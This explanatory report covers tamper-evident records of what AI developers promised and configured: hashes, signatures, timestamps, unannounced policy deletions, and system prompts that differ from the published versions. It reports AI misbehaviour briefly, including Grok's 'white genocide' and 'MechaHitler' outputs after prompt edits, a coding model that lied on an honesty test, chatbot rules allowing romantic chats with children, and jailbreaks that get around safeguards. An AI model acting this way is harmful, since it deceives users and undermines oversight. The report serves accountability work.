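# Keeping a tamper-evident record of what deployed AI systems were claimed and configured to do

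## What has to be recorded and what makes a record tamper-evident

Companies that develop AI systems publish test reports, rules for users, and statements of how a model ought to behave. They also decide how to configure each system, and they often revise both the documents and the configuration, sometimes several times a month. Someone investigating a harm therefore has to establish what the developer had promised by the day it happened and what was running then. The current website and model are poor guides, since the developer can edit or replace them. A tamper-evident record preserves this information in a form that lets anyone who checks it detect a later change.

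Suppose a chatbot tells a user to double a dose of heart medication, and the user ends up in hospital. The developer's published policy at the time required the assistant to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist. That policy is part of the *claim record*, which contains everything the developer had stated about the system. The *configuration record* covers how the system was set up, including the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), the system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's messages each time the model runs) and the filters. The *conduct record* contains what the system did, which here is the conversation. Assigning blame requires comparing all three. If someone had deleted a line about pharmacists from the system prompt a week earlier, the developer broke its promise through a change it could have caught. If the line was in place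 and the model didn't follow it, the promise relied on a safeguard that didn't work.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe what investigators would need to examine an incident involving an agent, a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment account. They ask for logs of every input and output, both of the model and of the code around it, and a change log for each model version. They also ask for the exact model version, its temperature (a setting that controls how random its word choices are) and random seed, and the identity, version and state of each tool. Where a tool's documentation is public, they suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. Public incident databases contain almost none of this information because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

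An investigator could not work out what an agent did from its configuration record alone, even a perfect one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, treats an agent's tool use as decided at run time rather than fixed in advance by developers. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, by copying the disk after each action and comparing successive copies. They recovered the settings file, older versions of it, and full transcripts of conversations and tool calls. But they also found that the same input need not leave the same traces twice, because the model, the machine and the accumulated context jointly determine which tool the agent calls. Re-running the old set-up is therefore weak evidence of what happened the first time, so the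 original run has to have been logged.

### What can change while the name stays the same

A model name identifies a product more than a fixed object. Some developers offer programmers both a snapshot, which is a fixed version with a permanent identifier, and an alias, which the developer can later point to a different version. A snapshot fixes the weights, but much else about the system can still change.

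OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several kinds of change to the models in ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with training to recognise distress but kept the model's name. In January 2026 it changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt. In May 2026 it removed a tool, the canvas workspace for writing and code, from two GPT-5.5 models. The October update also changed the software that routes each message to a model. OpenAI had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. After the update, it sent them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had picked the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model.

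Small configuration changes can alter how a deployed system behaves. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a less dramatic case. On April 16, 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, added an instruction to its coding product to give shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It had also lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works before answering, from March 4 to April 7. The model names stayed the same throughout.

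Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Two customers requesting the same model in the same minute could reach differently configured servers. A separate fault that month affected sampling, the step in which the system picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the model assigns.

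Safety classifiers, the separate models that screen a system's inputs and outputs, are designed to change. In plans it published in October 2024 and described as non-binding, Anthropic intended to update its classifiers regularly with newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Staff would be able to adjust the model's prompting until a patch was ready. A configuration record therefore has to track these changes, because a copy made on launch day will quickly be out of date.

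### The documents and how developers update them

The developer writes all the main documents in the claim record, and each kind has its own habits of revision.

A *system card* is a developer's report on a released model's abilities, tests and safeguards; shorter ones are called model cards. It is published at release and describes the version that was tested, which may differ from the one sold. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI cautioned that the production system might perform differently from the near-final version it had tested, because final parameters and system prompts could differ. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight such cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The documents rarely included the exact system prompt, and few described changes after release. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model was among the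 fuller ones and contains a changelog.

A *usage policy* sets out what customers may do with the system. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced on August 15 that new terms would take effect on September 15, and it summarized some of the changes. The company has also kept its June 2024 policy online, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it. OpenAI's policy ends with a changelog that describes each revision in about a sentence, which is too little to recover the earlier wording.

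A *behaviour specification* states how a model is meant to act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. OpenAI publishes its source on GitHub, a site that stores successive versions of a file, and planned to post new versions there regularly. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the document's highest level of authority and placed it above system-level instructions. The two had previously ranked equal. An investigator checking whether a model obeyed the right instruction therefore needs to know which version was current, because the August and October texts could lead to opposite conclusions.

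In a *safety framework*, a developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and says what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's update page lists eight versions from September 2023 to May 2026, and four of them have a redline, a copy marked to show every change. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, has no redline. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, includes a changelog.

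*Release notes* come closest to a public configuration record. OpenAI publishes them for ChatGPT and keeps a separate *Changelog* for programmers. The company chooses what to enter and when. An entry dated February 4, 2026 describes a partly unintended cut in thinking time that OpenAI made on January 10. The ChatGPT page has also shown "Updated: 2 days ago" instead of a date, which is useless in a saved copy.

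### Five properties, and three tools that supply some of them

An investigator can check any of these records for five properties. *Integrity* means the content has not changed since it was recorded. *Date* covers when a text existed and when it was in force, which can be a month apart, as with Anthropic's 2025 policy. *Authorship* refers to who issued it. *Completeness* means no version, component or entry is missing. *Correspondence* means the record matches the system that was running.

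Integrity is the easiest to secure, with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits, and the same file gives the same result on any computer. Changing "must" to "may" in the rule about pharmacists flips about half of those bits, so the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Smaller edits have the same effect. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' policies, compared captures of OpenAI's usage policy from June 29 and July 26, 2026. The only visible difference is four apostrophes, which are straight in the older text and curly in the newer, but the June hash begins ef7c40ea and the July hash 6ae20af2. Nobody could tell that the edit was trivial without comparing the two texts.

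Finding a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one would take on the order of 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. An author who prepares two matching versions in advance, one to publish and one to produce later, would need about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still far beyond any current computer. The practical weakness is storage, because a developer who keeps the policy and its hash on the same server can replace both. Someone else must therefore hold the hash before the dispute begins. A developer can lodge the hash of a confidential system prompt and keep the prompt itself secret for years, provided it adds a random string before hashing it so that outsiders can't guess short prompts and test them.

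What was hashed also matters. ConductAtlas lists two hashes for a capture of Anthropic's usage policy, one of the text its software extracted and one of the archived bytes. A new version of the extraction software can change the text hash even if the page hasn't changed, and a page redesign can change the byte hash without altering any of the policy's wording.

A hash does not show who made a change. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) records that Anthropic removed a three-word subtitle from its policy on March 6, and gives a hash for each of the two versions, which were captured three minutes apart. The hashes show that the captures differ, but not whether Anthropic edited the page in that interval or the tracker's software dropped the line.

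A digital signature fills that gap. The signer holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the document's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document. The signature doesn't prove who held the key, so someone who steals it can also produce valid signatures. It also doesn't prove when the document was signed, since the signer can write any date into the document before signing. Ordinary web pages, where most of the claim record appears, generally have no such signature. The encrypted connection assures a visitor that the page came from the company's site, but the visitor can't use the connection to prove this to a court afterwards.

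A trusted timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain time. The keeper of the document sends its hash to an outside authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them without ever seeing the document. A developer cannot get a June timestamp in December unless the authority cheats. However, the document may be much older than its timestamp, and the timestamp doesn't show that anyone published the document or that it was in force. For example, ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's policy on October 21, 2026, but the text is dated November 12. For a harm on November 1, an October timestamp would prove that the new rules had been written, but the old rules would still govern the case.

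| Property | Hash | Digital signature | Trusted timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Yes, if an outsider holds the hash | Yes, while the private key is safe | Yes, from the stamped time on |
| Date | No | No, the signer picks the date | Existence by a given time |
| Authorship | No | Yes, as far as the key identifies the signer | No |
| Completeness | No | No | No |
| Correspondence | No | No | No |

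Better cryptography can't fill the two bottom rows, because all three tools operate on a file that somebody has chosen to submit. A developer could timestamp five drafts of a policy in June and, in December, produce the one that suits its defence, with a genuine signature and date. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency systems built on logs, identifies the same remaining threat, which is that a dishonest operator can control what enters the log even when the cryptography is sound. Append-only logs with outside witnesses make it hard to remove an entry later or to show different readers different lists, but they can't supply an entry that nobody made.

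Correspondence fails when a record is genuine but doesn't describe the running system. For example, the server may have loaded a different system prompt from the one that was signed. Anthropic attributed its 2025 sampling fault to a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chips. By its account, the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. A signed and timestamped copy of Anthropic's source code would have been accurate, but the system would still have behaved differently from what the code specified. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about the software running on it, narrows the gap between the record and the system, though it would not have caught this bug either.

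### Who might alter a record

The developer has the most access and often the most to lose. It controls the website, the signing key and the internal logs, so it can rewrite a document, recompute the hash and sign again. Only a copy or hash already held outside the developer's control will expose the change. The developer can also decline to keep records, which Hicks counts among the strategies organisations use to avoid blame.

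When a rogue employee is the threat, the company is a victim and wants the record as much as the investigator does. Someone with permission to edit a system prompt may also be able to edit the log of edits. The remedy is to give those permissions to different people. An outside intruder has the same reason to erase traces and may also steal the signing key. If that happens, a document timestamped before the theft is still good evidence, but anything signed afterwards is suspect.

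Outsiders rely on archives and trackers to check the developer, but the people who run them can delete a capture, yield to a legal demand or make mistakes. ConductAtlas labels its policy summaries as written by a model and not read by any person, and it keeps a correction log of clauses it published and then withheld. This is decent practice, and it shows why the saved page should serve as the evidence rather than the summary.

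Litigants on either side may also tamper with the record. A claimant can crop a screenshot or trim a transcript, and has more opportunity to alter evidence when the system runs on their own computer. For example, the OpenClaw files that Gruber and Hilgert catalogued, including settings and transcripts, sit in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, many of them as plain text. Hicks argues that a sound scheme should both stop individuals from lying about their own evidence and let honest ones prove theirs is genuine.

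No record is tamper-proof (impossible to alter) against any of these people, because whoever controls a disk can overwrite or destroy what is on it. Tamper-evidence is a weaker and more attainable aim, and it works only if someone recomputes the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. It also does not restore what was lost. An investigator who finds that a policy no longer matches its hash knows that this is not the file someone recorded, but without a second copy elsewhere may never learn what the original said. Hicks recommends storing logs independently of the system for a related reason, which is that people may need them after the system, or the company behind it, has ceased to operate.

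## Known cases of policies and model documents being revised without notice

Since 2024, AI developers have removed several promises from their documents without telling readers, and outsiders could often prove it only because someone had kept the old text. Companies disclosed some changes more fully than others. In an *unannounced deletion*, the company removes a passage without mentioning it in any notice. Other changes are *announced but hard to find*, usually in a linked file. A *correction* replaces text that the company calls a mistake, and *page noise* alters a web page but not the document on it. Few of the cases are strictly silent revisions, because the company usually provided a notice, a date or an earlier version.

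### Unannounced deletions

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but did not mention the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. Its reporters already knew the clause, because the outlet had written the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. Most other people missed the edit until that report, as Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions, so the old wording is still easy to find.

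OpenAI disclosed that it had edited its policy page, but its stated reason didn't mention military use. According to Gadget Blog's *OpenAI’s policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, the company wrote in the page's changelog that it had made the update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy should make such discussions possible. The two answers are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI rewrote the policy partly to allow talks with the Pentagon, it changed what the policy permitted,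 and its note about clarity omitted the most important change. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, reached a similar view from the text alone. Khlaaf said that the old policy ruled out military uses, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much military activity is lawful.

The date of a policy change matters more to an investigator than the reason for it. A contractor who used ChatGPT to process an army's purchase orders would have broken the policy on January 9 but probably not on January 11.

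On February 4, 2025, Google removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. Google had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, and had promised in that passage not to build weapons, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", or technologies likely to cause overall harm. The replacement has three headings, beginning with "Bold Innovation", and no list of excluded uses. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported the change the same day, based on screenshots of the earlier page.

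Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* compares the two texts and shows a smaller change. Google had said it would not design or deploy technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Now it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with them. A search of the new page for "human rights" would still find a match, but a description of a process has replaced the flat refusal.

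Google did announce that it had new principles. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that the company was updating them "to focus on three core tenets". They cited global competition and national security but never mentioned the list Google had removed, an omission that Bicheno (2025) noted in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. The spokesperson also declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance, according to OODA Loop's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*.

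The old pledge is not hard to recover for someone who knows it existed. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, had a copy, and Google kept its 2018 blog post online under a note that sends readers to the current principles. Google wrote in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) that it had revised the principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", an explanation that doesn't mention the earlier pledge.

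Also in early 2025, Anthropic removed several voluntary commitments from its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it tracks such promises, initially without notice. The Biden administration had proposed the commitments, and Anthropic accepted them in July 2023 along with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the missing items included pledges to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse remained.

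Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the group on X. "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion," Clark wrote, adding that a fix was on its way and that the company still followed the commitments. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, though Clark did not quite say that. By Clark's account, the case belongs with the corrections. Readers could not have known this from the text alone, because the page looks the same whether a company has abandoned a promise or accidentally dropped it in a redesign.

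Anthropic now hosts archived copies of the page, but a single edit can still be hard to date. In one archived PDF, Anthropic (2024) lists the White House commitments fourth among eight. The header reads "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", but the text also describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a project on AI's effects on work that Anthropic (2026) dates to February 2025, so someone edited the page after the date in its header. The copy could come from the short period between the index's launch and the deletion, or from after the promised fix. The current page offers one archive for each half-year from January 2025 on. If each is a single saved version, a deletion that lasted a few weeks could fall between two of them.

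The Midas Project, which also campaigns on AI safety, publishes many of its findings on Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes on the project's behalf that commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with shipping a model. An investigator can disagree with that and still use the group's before-and-after texts. Watchtower is useful mostly because people check the pages regularly, since none of the three companies pointed to the passages it had removed.

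### Announced but hard to find

Two disputes over Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reached a critical point in the same week of May 2025. The policy then sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could substantially help someone obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it required stronger protection against theft of model weights. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on May 22, when it released Claude Opus 4.

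Eight days earlier, on May 14, the company had narrowed that security requirement. The ASL-3 standard had covered employees who tried to steal the weights, including those with access to "systems that process model weights". The revised standard excluded anyone with such access. Anthropic called the change minor and called these people "sophisticated insiders". It argued that theft of the weights adds little to the danger of amateurs making weapons, and that the risk from a model able to do a junior researcher's job doesn't depend on theft.

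Anthropic published the explanation and a redline of the two texts on its policy update page, so this was not a silent revision. But it didn't say which systems counted or how many employees could access them, and outsiders who work on AI safety objected mainly to the timing. They suspected that the company's defences met the new standard but not the old one. If so, Anthropic would have been in breach between the day it concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 and the day it rewrote the rule. It may equally have had temporary measures that satisfied the old text. The redline shows only what the policy required, so an investigator would need Anthropic's internal access records from before May 14 to find out which is true.

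The second dispute concerned Anthropic's promise, in the first version of the policy in 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day Opus 4 was released, the newsletter Obsolete pointed out that the current policy contained no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. They now stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define each one in advance.

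After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, the abilities that would trigger it. Obsolete answered that the original promise was more specific, since it also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close. Obsolete's reading fits the wording better, because the policy contained only part of what Anthropic promised in 2023.

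The summary on Anthropic's version history page didn't mention the dropped commitment, but a redline PDF linked from the same page did discuss it. Obsolete's writer added this clarification after publishing the article and explained the update in a note at the top. It seems the writer knew the old sentence and was looking for its removal but still overlooked the PDF at first. By then, the change had been public for about seven months.

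A redline is therefore excellent evidence of what changed, but it does little to notify readers. Anyone who opens Anthropic's file can see the exact old wording and its replacement, which OpenAI's 2024 changelog doesn't show. But OpenAI's changelog entry was on the policy page itself, where an ordinary reader might see it.

### Corrections

In August 2025, Reuters reporter Horwitz described a leaked internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The rulebook permitted the chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters sent questions earlier that month.

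Meta presented this as a correction, calling the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. That is hard to reconcile with the document's approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Meta also did not comment on a different passage, which allowed statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. The old wording is public only through a leak, and Meta did not release the revised rules, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* notes.

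Accounts also differ on when Meta revised the rules. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey wrote that the company had not revised them until the Reuters report made them public. He was relying on an article of August 14. By Horwitz's account, Meta made the edit earlier, after the questions and before the article. If a child had a harmful conversation with the chatbot in the second week of August, the rule in force that day would depend on which account is right, and only Meta's version history could show that.

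Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, understood why Meta kept the rulebook confidential but regretted the secrecy, because such documents are among the best guides to how a system will behave. Web archives can't save a file that was never online, but outsiders can sometimes infer a change in hidden rules from the system's answers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a tool that tracks over time which topics models refuse to write about. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation service and the Chinese model DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues. Some unannounced changes in company policy showed up in the refusals. This method can narrow down when a rule changed, but it can't supply the wording, and retraining a model could shift its refusals without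 any change of rule.

### Changes made in the open

Anthropic disclosed its largest retreat itself, publishing version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026 and explaining it in a blog post. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that the company separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals on which it would grade itself. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

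According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force a commercially ruinous slowdown, so Anthropic was under heavy pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. His explanation is unusually frank, and Google offered far less when dropping its weapons pledge.

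Accounts differ on what Anthropic promised. According to Gallagher, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, under the heading *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, describes it as a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. A company could keep one of these promises while breaking the other. Since version 3.0 has no redline, readers have to compare two long documents to find out exactly what Anthropic removed.

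A change can be harmful even when a company announces it openly. In July 2026 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Disclosure lets people establish what a company had promised on a given day, but they can still disagree about whether the promise should have changed.

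System cards can show their edits too. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 card April 23, 2026, and added a short note saying it had updated the card the next day with more information about safeguards in the API, the interface through which programmers use the model. From the note, someone investigating a harm from the first day of release would know not to rely on the current text about API safeguards, and which date to look for in an archive. They would still need the archived copy to tell which sentences were new. Meta's Muse Spark report goes further by including a changelog.

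A company can also drop a practice that the model's card still describes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reversed a hidden safeguard that it had disclosed in the card for Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) covered the case in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

### Page noise, and changes that leave no trace in the text

OpenAI's web pages for its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 system cards end with a "Keep reading" box of links to recent articles. The box changes when OpenAI publishes something new, which changes the page's hash. On September 7, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) flagged the GPT-5 page because two links in the box, one of them to a post called "The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead", had been replaced by newer ones. The wording of OpenAI's statement about whether the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm had not changed.

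An alert from three days earlier is worse, because its machine-written summary is wrong. According to the summary, OpenAI had removed the Hugging Face link from the GPT-5.5 page, shifting emphasis away from past security incidents. But the saved text that ConductAtlas prints underneath still contains the link, which had only moved from second to third place in the box. The only article removed was about data retention. Anyone who trusted the summary might have accused OpenAI of hiding an incident.

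ConductAtlas recorded one such rotation on July 30 and another on September 9. Between those dates, it flagged the two pages ten times and rated all ten changes low in severity. On August 2, it found that an article about mathematics had replaced one about safety. The only change it reported on August 21 was the removal of the words "GPT-5 System Card" from the top line. The Hugging Face link had already triggered alerts on both pages when it was added on August 27, as ConductAtlas recorded for GPT-5, so a single blog post produced flags both when its link was added and when it was removed.

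Comparing texts can also miss a change, because a company can alter what a rule requires by interpreting it differently. One of Gallagher's two examples is a framework xAI published in August 2025, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

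In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy, that classification appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Neither company had to change the wording of its policy to do this, so software that detects edits would have missed both cases. Watchtower lists them, but someone had to compare the framework with the release to find them.

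### Would constant notices bury the important changes?

Developers have good reasons to keep editing. Models and the known risks change fast, and a safety framework unchanged since 2023 would be a poor guide to the systems now on sale. Google says that it reviews its policies consistently and updates them when needed, and Anthropic describes its own as designed to evolve. Obsolete, which criticises unannounced edits, accepts that not every detail of a safety plan should be fixed. A company may also understand a risk properly only when it is about to face it, so a rule that it loosens shortly before a launch may reflect better knowledge rather than convenience.

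ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 platforms and more than 9,000 provisions. If every company had to send a notice for each edited line, readers would soon dismiss the notices without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. Ten alerts about a box of links show how trivial such notices can be.

This argument is sound for links, typos and apostrophes, but not for the documents from which the promises disappeared, because those change too rarely for notices to overwhelm anyone. Google's weapons pledge stood for more than six years before the company removed it. Anthropic has issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy roughly once every four or five months.

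A developer's own staff make the edits, so it doesn't have to guess which ones matter, as tracking software does. Anthropic's spokesperson told Obsolete that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it to account. Somebody must have written down what a change does by the time it is approved. Obsolete asks only that the company flag any change important enough to need the trust's approval.

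A useful notice can be short. "We no longer ban all military and warfare uses" is nine words, one more than OpenAI's explanation about clarity and guidance. A line like that, accompanied by a complete redline, would serve both casual readers and investigators. The main added drawback for the company is embarrassment, which is probably the real obstacle and is also a reason not to leave the wording entirely to the developer.

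Late changes are easier to defend, since a company sometimes learns in May that the rule it wrote the previous October was badly drawn. But people outside the company can argue for a better rule only if they see the draft before it applies. Anthropic gave its users a month's warning of the usage policy that took effect in September 2025, but it made the ASL-3 change only eight days before the launch that relied on it. The difference may be innocent, since customers need time to adapt and a company doesn't need advance notice of rules that bind only itself. Still, Anthropic wrote the safety framework to reassure the public, and a two-week comment period starting on May 14 would have delayed Claude Opus 4 by six days. An urgent repair to a safeguard couldn't wait that long, but this change loosened the existing rule.

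## Published system prompts and safeguards compared with what was running

Even if a developer publishes its system prompt and never silently revises it, an investigator may still have the wrong text. The developer's software assembles a longer text for the model to read in each conversation, and the published prompt is usually only one part of it. Anthropic and xAI have done more than their main rivals to publish their chat assistants' prompts, but instructions missing from the published versions have been found in both companies' systems.

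### From template to prompt

Published prompts are normally templates, with gaps for a program to fill in and conditions for it to check. xAI writes its Grok prompts in a template language called Jinja. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese repost of the Grok 3 file, shows two of these conditions. A sentence about searching the web is left out if the switch "disable_search" is on, and a sentence about remembering past conversations is included only if "enable_memory" is on. These two switches can produce four different prompts, and the file doesn't record which one a particular user got.

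Claude's apps also give the model text beyond the core prompt. Suppose someone opens Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with memory turned on and a saved preference for short answers. The software replaces a placeholder in the core prompt with the current date and time, then adds instructions for the enabled features, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the user's preference. Later, if a classifier flags something, the software may attach a reminder to one of the user's messages. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that includes the prompt in English, names six such reminders, including "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder", but doesn't give their wording.

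Anthropic doesn't publish the tool descriptions either. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude for exact copies and got a list of 23 tools, ranging from web search to recipe display (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026).

These omissions can mislead someone who compares two published prompts. The Fable 5 prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The published prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, doesn't mention this, so Anthropic seemed to have withdrawn the ability. But *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about it and getting a fuller set of rules, which tell the model to try several times to redirect the user before giving a warning. According to the model's answer, the rules came from a separate block placed after the core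 prompt. A model can invent such details, so the answer is weak evidence of the exact wording, but better evidence that an unpublished block exists.

Business customers who write their own system prompts face a similar problem, because a log of everything they send to a model can omit text that the provider adds. In August 2025, Willison used OpenAI's API to ask GPT-5 for the current date, which the model could not have learned in training, and got the right answer. The model still gave the correct date when he supplied a system prompt that said only "speak french". OpenAI was evidently adding its own text. Another user extracted what looked like that text, including a default wordiness of 3 on a ten-point scale, though Willison could not confirm it.

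For a configuration record, the developer needs to keep either the assembled text of each conversation or the template version, variable values, switches and added blocks needed to rebuild it.

### Grok from May to July 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok's X account began posting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. It posted one even when asked to confirm a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Within a few hours the replies stopped and many were deleted, so part of the record of Grok's behavior disappeared before xAI had given any explanation.

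xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15 it blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. PST the day before. California was on daylight time in May, so read literally that means 4:15 by local clocks. An investigator trying to match the change to individual replies would need xAI's server logs to remove the hour of doubt.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that described Elon Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed that incident on an employee who had pushed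 through an unapproved edit.

This time xAI promised additional checks on employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces. xAI had already reversed the May 14 edit, and in the statement it described the inserted text only as directing "a specific response on a political topic".

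The repository had its first serious test in early July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the prompt on July 8, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison guessed from the published prompts that two instructions were responsible: to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

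xAI then published its own explanation, which blamed different text, including the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

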